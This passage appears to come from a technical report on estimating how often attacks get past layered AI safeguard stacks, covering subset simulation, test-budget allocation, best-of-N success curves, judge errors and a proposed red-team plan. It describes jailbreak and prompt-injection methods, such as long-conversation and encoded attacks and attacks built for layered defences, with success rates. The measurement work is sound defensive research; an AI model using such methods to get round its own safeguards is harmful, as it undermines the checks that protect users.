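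Research on splitting has produced similar allocation rules. *Multilevel branching splitting algorithm for estimating rare event probabilities* (2016) finds that, for a fixed cost, the copies of each survivor should together produce one new survivor on average. A designer who can place the levels freely can arrange this, but safeguard layers have fixed bypass rates. *A Splitting Method for SDE Terminal-Law Estimation* (2026) divides a fixed budget using the square root of each stage's contribution to the variance, adjusted for costs. This is essentially the same rule as for layers, applied to random processes that evolve over time.

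### Subset simulation

Resampling replies doesn't help if the next layer also reads the prompt. The developer then has to vary the prompts themselves. Siu-Kui Au and James Beck developed a method for the equivalent problem in structural engineering, where a building's response to a given earthquake is fixed and only the earthquake varies. Zuev (2015), in *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation*, explains how it works, typically with 1,000 inputs at a time:

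1. Draw 1,000 random inputs and score each by how close it comes to causing failure, for example by how far the roof moves.
2. Keep the 100 with the highest scores and set a threshold just below them. About one input in ten exceeds it.
3. Make random changes to the survivors, rejecting any that fall below the threshold, until there are again 1,000 inputs above it.
4. Set a higher threshold in the same way, and continue until at least 100 of the 1,000 inputs cause failure.
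5. Multiply the final share of failures by 0.1 for each threshold.

In Zuev's example, the true failure probability was one in ten billion. The method estimated it at 1.58 in ten billion, using nine thresholds and 9,100 samples. The same number of direct tests would almost certainly have produced no failures.

Keeping a tenth of the samples each time is a compromise, because keeping fewer means fewer thresholds but more samples for each one. Zuev considers 0.1 nearly optimal, while *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* (2026) gives a range of 0.1 to 0.3. For the chat route, a monitor that produces a numerical harm score could supply an extra threshold. A fifth of the attacks that pass the filter might pass a looser threshold, and a fifth of those might pass the real one, which gives the conditional rate of 0.04.

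The changes in step 3 must not distort the distribution of inputs. After each proposed change, the method compares how likely the old and new inputs are in the original distribution, and rejects some changes that lead to less likely inputs. Many jailbreak searches also modify promising prompts, but without this check. They are good at finding bypasses, but the share of their prompts that succeed is a poor estimate of how often the original attacks would succeed.

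Nobody knows these relative likelihoods for attacks written by people, but they are known for text from a language model and for attacks that a program assembles at random from a list of techniques, as FAR.AI's program did. With program-assembled attacks, if all combinations are equally likely, swapping one randomly chosen technique for another leaves the distribution unchanged. With model-written text, Dorman and colleagues cut a generated story at a random point, had the model write a new ending, and accepted or rejected the result. A developer could vary model-written attacks in the same way.

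Survivors produced by small changes are not independent of one another. Zuev explains that both very small and very large changes increase this dependence. Very small changes produce near copies, while very large ones mostly fail, so the method keeps repeating the old input. For example, a prompt with one altered word will probably get the same verdicts as before, while a complete rewrite may no longer pass the filter.

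The survivors may also miss an entire type of failure. Helal and Elvira (2025), in *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability*, warn that one version of subset simulation can end up sampling only one type. Suppose 3 percent of the attempts that pass the chat filter use a trick that always defeats the monitor, and the monitor lets through 1 percent of the rest. The conditional rate is then about 0.04, as before. But with 38 survivors, the chance that none of them uses the trick is 31 percent. If none of the small variations on them uses it either, the 620 monitor tests will give a rate of about 0.01, and the developer will be back at the product estimate of 0.001.

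### Rare events in language models

Subset simulation needs a score that rises as an input approaches failure. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) points out that many failures of AI systems are yes-or-no events, such as whether an agent deleted important data. The ideal score would be the probability of eventual failure given what has happened so far. At the start, this is the number the developer wants to estimate. A developer could train another model to predict it, but if failures occur once in a million runs, a million runs will supply about one failure to learn from.

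A poor score, or a poor way of making changes, can leave the method stuck. When Yang and colleagues tried Dorman and colleagues' approach on events with known probabilities, it produced no hits for events rarer than about one in 100,000. Their own method alters the model's weights to make the rare output more common, then corrects for the change. This is importance sampling, which *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also uses for harmful replies. In the tests that were easiest to check, for events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, Yang and colleagues' method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling. However, it estimates how often a fixed prompt leads to a rare output, so it does not cover the variation among attacks, which is mostly what a red team has to deal with.

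Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, did vary the inputs, using splitting to estimate how often random text would make a small language model choose a particular next word or word fragment. Because text is hard to change gradually, they varied the model's internal activations instead, using a distribution fitted to real activations. The estimates were wrong when the fitted distribution was wrong. A safeguard stack adds another problem, because a generated activation may not correspond to any prompt, and a filter that reads text could not score it.

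### SCARCE

*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, June 2026) applies subset simulation to jailbreaks, replacing the engineer's score with one learned from examples. An encoder turns each model response into a list of numbers, and a "ruler" measures how close that list is to those of known failures. The rest is ordinary subset simulation, which sets each threshold so that about a tenth of the samples exceed it, then makes random changes to the samples that do.

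The ruler's idea of failure does not match real jailbreaks exactly. The method therefore estimates the probability of a high ruler score and multiplies it by a correction:

$$P(\text{jailbreak}) = P(\text{high score}) \times \frac{\text{precision}}{\text{recall}}$$

Precision is the share of high-scoring responses that are jailbreaks, and recall is the share of jailbreaks that score high. Both come from labelled examples.

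Wang and colleagues say that to estimate a probability of one in 100,000, subset simulation needs about 100,000 samples, whereas direct sampling needs about ten million for a 10 percent error. This hundredfold saving is calculated from the general theory. Their jailbreak experiment did not test it, because its jailbreaks were common.

Wang and colleagues had one language model attack another, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, over 20 turns for each of 2,016 requests, about half of them harmful. A third model, Llama Guard 3, judged the replies and also supplied the numbers for the encoder. At a given turn, 5 to 25 percent of attacks succeeded. To make a successful attack a rare event, they assumed only a small fraction of users are attackers and multiplied the success rate by that fraction. With one attacker in 1,000 users, the result is on the order of one in 10,000.

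But if the fraction is known, the developer only has to estimate the success rate among attackers. A 10 percent relative error requires 300 independent attempts if that rate is 25 percent and 1,900 if it is 5 percent. Multiplying the rate by the known fraction does not change the relative error, so direct sampling would have worked well here.

The best ruler's estimates differed from the reference values by 2.6 percent on average. The reference values were uncertain by 27.9 percent, so this close agreement with one dataset does not show that the estimates are accurate to within 2.6 percent. The correction also makes some agreement likely, because a labelled sample good enough to measure both precision and recall already contains a count of jailbreaks, from which one can calculate their rate directly.

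Other results show that accuracy depends heavily on the ruler and the labels. A ruler that was among the best at detecting misread images of handwritten digits had an average error of 57 percent on jailbreaks, and the one with the smallest error on digits was off by a factor of about 40. More samples did not correct the bias. When Wang and colleagues switched attack styles, the best ruler had an error of 2.9 percent after they recalculated the correction with new labels. With the old correction, the estimate was about 42 percent too low.

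A developer with a strong stack may have no labelled failures, or only one, as in the campaign against Anthropic's production cascade. The method is also limited because Wang and colleagues treat the fraction of attackers as a fixed multiplier and do not model how users behave. Any increase in attacks after someone publishes a jailbreak would have to be estimated separately.

The paper also offers a guarantee that holds even if the developer stops early. Under its assumptions, there is at most a 5 percent chance that the estimate is ever 20 or more times the true probability. Because this guarantee limits overestimates, it gives a lower bound on the true probability, not the upper bound that Wang and colleagues describe. An estimate of zero would always satisfy it. A developer who wants an upper bound still needs something like the rule of three.

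### Layers that change what later layers see

Logging mode assumes that a layer's verdict is the same whether or not the other layers are active. This is plausible for a filter that reads the prompt and a monitor that reads the reply, but not for a layer that rewrites the prompt or changes how the model answers. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's test on 800 prompts, adding the refusal-priming prompt left only 3 of the model's original replies unchanged, and the perturbation aggregator left none. An output filter tested on the original replies would have read text that the model almost never produces with those layers active.

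The developer can still use the chain rule if the layers that alter text stay active and in their normal order, with only the blocking turned off. The conditional rates apply only to that order. Alotaibi and Ahmed treat the same seven layers in a different order as a different system.

Even without such layers, rerunning a prompt can change the reply. Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated 700 runs with settings meant to make the model's output repeatable, and 6.3 percent of the replies differed from the originals. A developer should therefore save each reply and have every output layer score the saved copy. In a longer conversation, logging mode also lets the attacker continue after a turn that the real stack would have blocked. Any turns after that one should not count as bypasses, because they would never have happened.

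Attackers who search against the whole stack cause a more basic problem. The chain rule is exact for a given set of attempts, but these attackers use the stack's responses to produce a different set. Red-teamers in logging mode should therefore see only what the deployed stack would have shown them. If they saw every layer's verdict, they could work on one layer at a time, which is easier than what most real attackers face, and if they saw blocked replies, they would have information that real attackers don't get. Even with the right feedback, their later attempts build on earlier ones, so survivors saved from the first day of a campaign may be a poor sample of what the same people would send on the last day.

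## Which attacks should the budget be spent on, and what if attackers adapt?

A bypass rate depends on the attacks, so a developer has to decide which attacks the estimate should cover before dividing tests among the safeguards. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat a reported success rate as an estimate of a quantity that depends on a threat model and on how the results of several tries at one request are combined. The threat model specifies what counts as success, how often each harmful request comes up, and what attackers know and can do.

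One study reported a success rate of 0.89 for one jailbreak method and 0.31 for a rival, both against the same Llama 2 model. The higher-scoring method had 392 tries at each request and needed only one to succeed, while the rival was scored on a single response to its final prompt. A request that works one time in a hundred has a 0.98 probability of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. The gap between 0.89 and 0.31 therefore doesn't show which method is better.

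A developer might want any of these numbers:

- the average bypass rate over the attacks it expects, to forecast incidents
- the bypass rate of the attack family that works best, to plan for an attacker who knows which one to use
- the chance that an attacker succeeds within $N$ tries

The numbers can differ greatly for the same stack, and estimating each one requires a different division of the tests. Suppose 70 percent of attacks are jailbreak prompts copied from the internet, and the stack lets through 0.001 of them. Another 20 percent hide the request in a text encoding, and 0.01 of those get through. The last 10 percent build up to the request over a long conversation, and 0.1 of those get through.

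### The average over expected attacks

Let $w_f$ be the share of expected attacks that come from family $f$, and $p_f$ the stack bypass rate for that family. If the developer makes $n_f$ attempts from each family and weights the observed rates by $w_f$, the variance of the estimated average is

$$\sum_f \frac{w_f^2\,p_f(1-p_f)}{n_f}$$

This has the same form as the leading error on a route with several layers, so the same argument gives the best division:

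$$n_f \propto w_f\sqrt{p_f(1-p_f)}$$

This is Neyman allocation again, with attack families as the groups.

| Attack family | Share of attacks | Stack bypass rate | $w_f\sqrt{p_f(1-p_f)}$ | Share of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied prompts | 0.7 | 0.001 | 0.022 | 31% |
| Encoded text | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.020 | 28% |
| Long conversations | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.030 | 42% |

Long conversations contribute 0.01 of the 0.0127 average bypass rate. With 1,000 attempts, the best division gives a relative standard error of 0.18. An equal split does almost as well here, because the most common family is also the one that rarely gets through. Dividing the attempts in proportion to traffic (700, 200 and 100) gives 0.27, and would need about 2,250 attempts to match the best division.

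The developer must apply the weights afterwards, because the raw success rate is too high. Under the best division, about 45 of the 1,000 attempts get through, so the raw rate is 0.045, 3.5 times the true average.

If every attempt fails and the developer wants an upper bound on the average success rate, the best choice becomes dividing the attempts in proportion to the traffic. The 95% bound is then about three times the largest value of $w_f/n_f$. A thousand failed attempts give a bound of 0.003 under this division, but about 0.007 under the Neyman division, which tests the most common family too little.

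Each family's share of attacks is usually the weakest part of the calculation. Suppose attackers notice that long conversations work and start using them for half of all attacks. If the other two families keep their relative sizes, the average rises from 0.0127 to 0.0515, even though the stack has not changed. This fourfold increase is far larger than the 18 percent sampling error. A developer can recalculate the average when the traffic changes only if they have kept the rate for each family.

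### Learning the division during testing

Neyman allocation needs the bypass rates, and a small pilot estimates them badly when bypasses are rare. *TS-Neyman* (Morikawa, Pervin and Kim, 2026) avoids relying on one early estimate. For each group, it keeps a probability distribution for the unknown variance and draws a value from it. It then calculates how much one more test in each group would reduce the error if the drawn values were correct, and tests the group with the largest reduction. Because the draws vary most for groups with few tests, a group that has shown no failures still gets tested again.

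They tried this on five invented groups with error rates from 2 to 35 percent and budgets from 100 to 2,000 tests. The squared error stayed within about 15 percent of that of an allocation based on the true rates. An equal split had 36 to 49 percent more squared error than that allocation, and a two-stage method with a very small pilot had up to 38 times as much.

The same pattern appeared in estimates of how often a classifier mislabels online comments. The new method's squared error stayed within about 8 percent of the ideal, while the two-stage method's went from 1.3 times the ideal with 100 labels to 15.7 times with 2,000. The larger budget didn't help because the two-stage method sent most of it to the wrong groups.

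These findings support updating the division of the budget as results come in, but the rarest errors in both tests occurred about 2 percent of the time. Nobody knows how well the method would do with a bypass rate of 0.1 percent. Morikawa and colleagues also warn that concentrating on a single average can leave some groups, even ones that matter for safety, with very few tests, and they recommend a minimum number of tests for each group.

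Another approach is to predict the hard cases before testing. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, had a smaller model answer every question in a benchmark ten times. They grouped the questions by how much the answers varied, then gave more of the labelling budget to the groups with more variation. With 70 labels, this reduced the squared error by up to 28 percent compared with random sampling. Reaching the same precision took 15 to 28 percent fewer labels, or 22.9 percent fewer on average.

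The rule adds 0.75 to each group's estimated standard deviation, which can't exceed 0.5. Two groups of equal size therefore never differ in their number of tests by more than a factor of about 1.7, so the rule is unlikely to neglect a group, though its savings are modest. Liu and colleagues used benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and image understanding, not attacks. For safeguards, the cheap substitute might be an older stack or a smaller model, but the method would help only if the same attacks were hard to stop on both the substitute and the new stack.

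### An attacker who can choose the family

An attacker who knows which family of attacks works best can use only that family, whatever mix of attacks the developer forecast. On the invented stack, this attacker uses long conversations and has a bypass rate of 0.1, nearly eight times the average. Against such an attacker, the families' shares of traffic no longer matter, so a family that makes up 0.1 percent of today's attacks but might have the highest bypass rate should get as many tests as one that makes up 70 percent.

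The budget should then go to finding the family with the highest rate and measuring that rate. When the gap between families is large, a few tests are enough to find it. With 50 attempts per family, long conversations produce more bypasses than either of the other families in about 97 percent of pilots. Separating rates of 0.10 and 0.08 would take about 1,600 attempts per family to make the difference twice its standard error. But picking the wrong one of those two understates the maximum by only 0.02, so separating them is rarely worth the extra attempts.

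After using a pilot to choose an attack family, the developer should measure that family's success rate with fresh attempts. If 20 families all have a true success rate of 0.01 and each gets 50 pilot attempts, the highest observed rate will average about 0.042. The top family probably just had a lucky pilot, and reporting its pilot result would overstate its success rate about fourfold.

Several red-teaming systems treat the choice of attack as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler learns by trial which slot machine pays best. *RedTWIZ* (2025) compares four rules, from cycling through all the attack strategies to favouring those that have worked or have been tried only a few times. *Red-Bandit* (2025) uses such a rule to pick an attack style, and notes that theory gives the number of queries needed to identify the best one with high confidence. These rules suit a search for the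 most effective family. However, the search's overall success rate estimates neither the average success rate across families nor the highest, because it mixes good and bad families in proportions set by the search.

Using the attack families that worked best before may not replace the search, because their success rate can fall sharply when a safeguard is added. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) tested this with a fixed library of 30 attacks and five tries per harmful request. Trying attacks in order of their past success rates broke GPT-5.2 on 77 percent of requests with no added safeguard, but on only 19 percent with Llama Guard in place.

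That fall came partly from the safeguard and partly from using the wrong attacks. The attack that had ranked first dropped out of the top ten, and the one that had ranked seventh became the best. A scheduler that used the results so far and a language model's judgement of which attacks suited each request succeeded on 34.6 percent within the same five tries. A developer relying on the old order would have reported little more than half the success rate the same library could achieve.

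Old results are still better than none when the stack has not changed much. Without old results, trying attacks in random order succeeded on 19 percent of requests against GPT-5.2 with no added safeguard, and a bandit rule that learned only from the current results succeeded on 64 percent. A reasonable compromise is to use past rankings to choose which attack families enter the pilot, then use the pilot on the actual stack to decide which families get more tests.

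However good the search is, the highest success rate among the tested attack families is only a lower limit on what an attacker free to choose any attack could achieve, because the tests can't include families that nobody has invented yet.

### Success within $N$ tries

If each try independently succeeds with probability $p$, an attacker succeeds at least once in $N$ tries with probability $1-(1-p)^N$. For $p = 0.1$ and ten tries, this is 0.65. The formula can be badly wrong when $p$ is an average over attackers or requests with very different chances of success. The table compares three ways of attacking the invented stack.

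| Tries | New family at random for each try | Same family throughout, chosen at random | Always long conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 0.72 | 0.29 | above 0.999 |
| 1,000 | above 0.999 | 0.74 | above 0.999 |

The random choices use the expected shares, so the first two kinds of attacker have the same chance of success on a single try. After 100 tries, attackers who change families succeed more than twice as often as those who stick to one, because most who stick to one keep repeating copied prompts that rarely work.

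Real models show a similar slowdown. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a strong prompt injection got past Opus 4.5 on 4.7 percent of single tries, 33.6 percent of the time within ten tries, and 63 percent within 100. If every try had the same 4.7 percent chance of success, the formula would give 38 percent for ten tries and 99 percent for 100. The first estimate is close, but the second is far too high.

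Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, give each harmful request its own success rate. A Best-of-N attacker keeps trying until one of $N$ tries works. Feng and colleagues assume that the rates follow a beta distribution with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which they estimate from the number of successes on each request. For large $N$, the share of requests that the attacker breaks is approximately

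$$1-\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The parameter $\alpha$ determines how quickly the remaining requests give way. If $\alpha$ is 0.4, ten times as many tries leave about 40 percent of the previously unbroken requests still unbroken. The version that worked best starts from $S_n$, the observed share of requests broken within $n$ tries, and extrapolates:

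$$\hat S_N = 1-(1-S_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\hat\alpha}$$

The test covered 159 harmful requests, three attack methods, two models and two automatic judges. From 100 tries per request, the method predicted the share of requests broken within 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points and a largest error of about 6. This takes 15,900 tries instead of 159,000.

A simpler method had an average error of 12.04 points on the same data. It also gave each request its own success rate, but it used the observed rate directly, so it treated a request with no successes in 100 tries as one that would never succeed. The improvement therefore comes from allowing for success rates too small to show up in 100 tries. Using one rate for all requests has the opposite fault, as the Opus 4.5 figures show.

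The beta distribution won't fit every system. One that matches the Opus 4.5 results for one and ten tries would predict about 85 percent for 100 tries, well above the reported 63 percent. Feng and colleagues estimate the distribution from separate counts for each request, which are more informative than two averages, but a developer should still check the prediction against some longer runs. The method also needs some successes, because if no request succeeds in the first $n$ tries, the data don't show how fast the risk will grow.

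The number of tries can change which attack seems best. In Feng and colleagues' tests on GPT-4.1-mini, random changes to letters and capitals did worse than a trained attack model on one try but overtook it by the fifteenth. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) found that a rewriting attack had a 64 percent success rate with up to 25 responses per request, while a fictional-scenario attack had a 32 percent success rate with one. When both attacks were limited to five responses per request, the rates were 16 percent for rewriting and 66 percent for fictional scenarios. The change also reduced the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

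### Scoring errors grow with repeated tries

An automatic judge that wrongly counts harmless replies as harmful can dominate the estimate for a strong stack. If the judge recognises a share $t$ of true bypasses and falsely reports a share $e$ of failed attempts as bypasses, Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected measured rate is

$$t\,p + e\,(1-p)$$

If the true bypass rate for copied prompts is 0.001, a judge with $t = 0.9$ and $e = 0.01$ would give a measured rate of about 0.011. More than 90 percent of the reported bypasses would be mistakes, but there would be few enough for a person to check them all with little effort.

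False positives also accumulate over repeated attempts. If the judge mistakes one failed attempt in 1,000 for a bypass, it will report at least one bypass in 63 percent of runs of 1,000 attempts, even if every attempt fails. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) models Best-of-N attacks with ideas from physics and includes a false-positive rate for each reply. It also separates differences between requests from differences between rewordings of the same request.

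Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to a small Llama 2 model 100 times each without changing the wording. A check for refusal phrases found at least one success on every request, but a language model judge found one on only half. One of the researchers informally put the figure at about 42 percent. The language model judge had found no successes when the model answered each request once, so repeated asking probably revealed real failures, though fewer than the phrase check suggested.

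### Attacks built for the stack

Testing a new system only with known attacks can make it look safer than it is. In early 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, reported tests of agent hijacking, in which hidden instructions take control of an AI agent. An upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted older attacks much better than its predecessor, but attacks succeeded far more often when red-teamers developed them specifically for the new model. In the same tests, according to Weights & Biases, repeating each attack raised the average success rate from 57 to 80 percent.

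Upper bounds from failed attempts don't cover attackers who adapt. After about 6,000 prompt injection attempts had failed against one system, Willison (2026) still advised against relying on such defences where an attack could cause irreversible damage. The rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.0005 on the success rate, but only for attempts of the same kind. Dziemian (2026) reports on a larger public competition in which 464 red-teamers made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack agents based on 13 models, and every model failed at least once.

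When testers adapt, each attempt builds on the last, so the share of attempts that succeed is no longer a meaningful measure. *Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) instead records how much effort the first success takes. Its automated attacker plans a harmful task as a series of innocent-looking steps, then adjusts its messages when the target refuses. It gets up to ten plans per scenario and ten turns per plan.

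They plot a discovery curve, which shows the share of scenarios broken after one plan, two plans and so on. A scenario that survives all ten plans counts as unbroken so far, much as a medical study treats patients who are alive when it ends. They then add up the curve's heights after each plan to get a single score. If a system fails in 60 percent of scenarios, the score is 6.0 when every failure comes on the first plan and 0.6 when every failure comes on the tenth, although the final success rate is the same in both cases.

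On a measure of harmful task completion, a single prompt scored 16.0 against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the adaptive attacker scored 32.3. Against GPT-5.1, the scores were 24.3 and 34.1. Some of that gain may come from having more tries, because Talokar and colleagues kept the best result from up to ten plans. A fairer baseline would repeat the single prompt as many times.

Their results on inside knowledge are mixed. When the attacker knew which tools the agent had, harmful task completion rose by 8.5 percent on average, but the share of scenarios with complete success fell for two of the five models. Knowing tool names is a minor advantage compared with knowing how a safeguard stack works, so the success of *STACK*, the attack designed for layered defences, is stronger evidence for including testers who know the design.

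### A plan for 1,000 attempts

The following plan is a proposal based on this evidence, and nobody has tested it as a whole. It assumes that producing attacks costs much more than running the layers.

1. **Define the target.** Before testing, write down what counts as a harmful reply, which harmful requests to use, the expected share of each attack family, and what the testers may know.
2. **Pilot: 300 attempts.** Make 50 attempts from each of six families. These could be the three above and three newer methods that are still too rare to have a meaningful share of traffic. Turn off blocking so that every layer scores every attempt.
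3. **Second stage: 500 attempts.** Spend 250 on the family with the most bypasses, as ten tries at each of 25 new requests. Split the other 250 equally between the remaining families with a meaningful share of traffic. Keep blocking off.
4. **Expert tests: 200 attempts.** Give four people who know how the stack works 50 attempts each. Turn blocking on, and let them see only what a real user would see.

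If the three newer families each have a bypass rate of 0.01, the pilot ranks long conversations first about 94 percent of the time. When two families are nearly tied, the developer can divide the 250 attempts between them.

If the 250 new attempts are independent, they estimate the rate of 0.1 with a relative standard error of 0.19. But the outcomes of tries at the same request are probably correlated, and a correlation of 0.1 would raise the error to 0.26. Repeating requests reduces precision, but it lets the developer see directly how many requests break within ten tries. Under the beta model with that correlation, the share would be about 52 percent, compared with 65 percent if all requests were equally easy. An estimate from 25 requests would be rough, with a standard error of about 10 percentage points.

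Together, the first two rounds estimate the average over expected attacks with a relative standard error of about 0.22, or 0.25 with the same correlation. Using all 1,000 attempts to estimate the average would reduce this to 0.18. The developer therefore loses fairly little precision by also learning about the worst family and skilled attackers.

Every layer scores the same attempts in the first two rounds, so these estimates don't assume that the layers are independent. As before, any layer that changes the input to later layers has to stay active.

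The expert tests are meant to find methods that the six families missed, so their results should not go into the average. Each tester counts as one campaign. If all four fail, the chance that the next such tester would succeed within 50 attempts could still be as high as 53 percent. If one succeeds, the developer should make the method a seventh family and measure its success rate with new attempts.

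If the stack is very strong, the pilot may find no bypasses, leaving no obvious family to concentrate on. The developer can then divide the second stage so that the totals for the three familiar families match their expected shares of traffic. If all 650 of those attempts fail, the upper bound on the average is about 0.0046. The developer could also reasonably move some of the second stage to the expert testers, since more failures of known attacks would add little information about new ones.

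### What to report

Readers can use the results for their own purposes only if the developer publishes enough detail. A useful report would include:

- the definition of a bypass, the source of the harmful requests, and the routes and safeguards tested
- attempts and bypasses for each attack family before weighting, with the assumed shares of traffic
- how often each combination of layers passed the same attempt
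- the share of requests broken after each number of tries
- the judge's error rates and how many reported bypasses a person checked
- the number of expert testers, the time they spent, what they knew, and how many failed

It should also give intervals or upper bounds for the estimated rates, and explain how attempts by the same person or at the same request affect them. It should label the average, the highest family rate and the chance of success within $N$ tries separately.

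Some companies already publish parts of this. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 separates results by setting, number of attempts and whether safeguards were active. In a restricted coding environment, prompt injections never succeeded in 200 attempts, even without safeguards. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time without safeguards. Within 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6 percent without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them. A single average would hide how much the risk differs between these settings.

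This level of detail is still unusual. When VentureBeat compared prompt injection results from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta in 2026, only Anthropic showed how attack success rates rose with repeated attempts.
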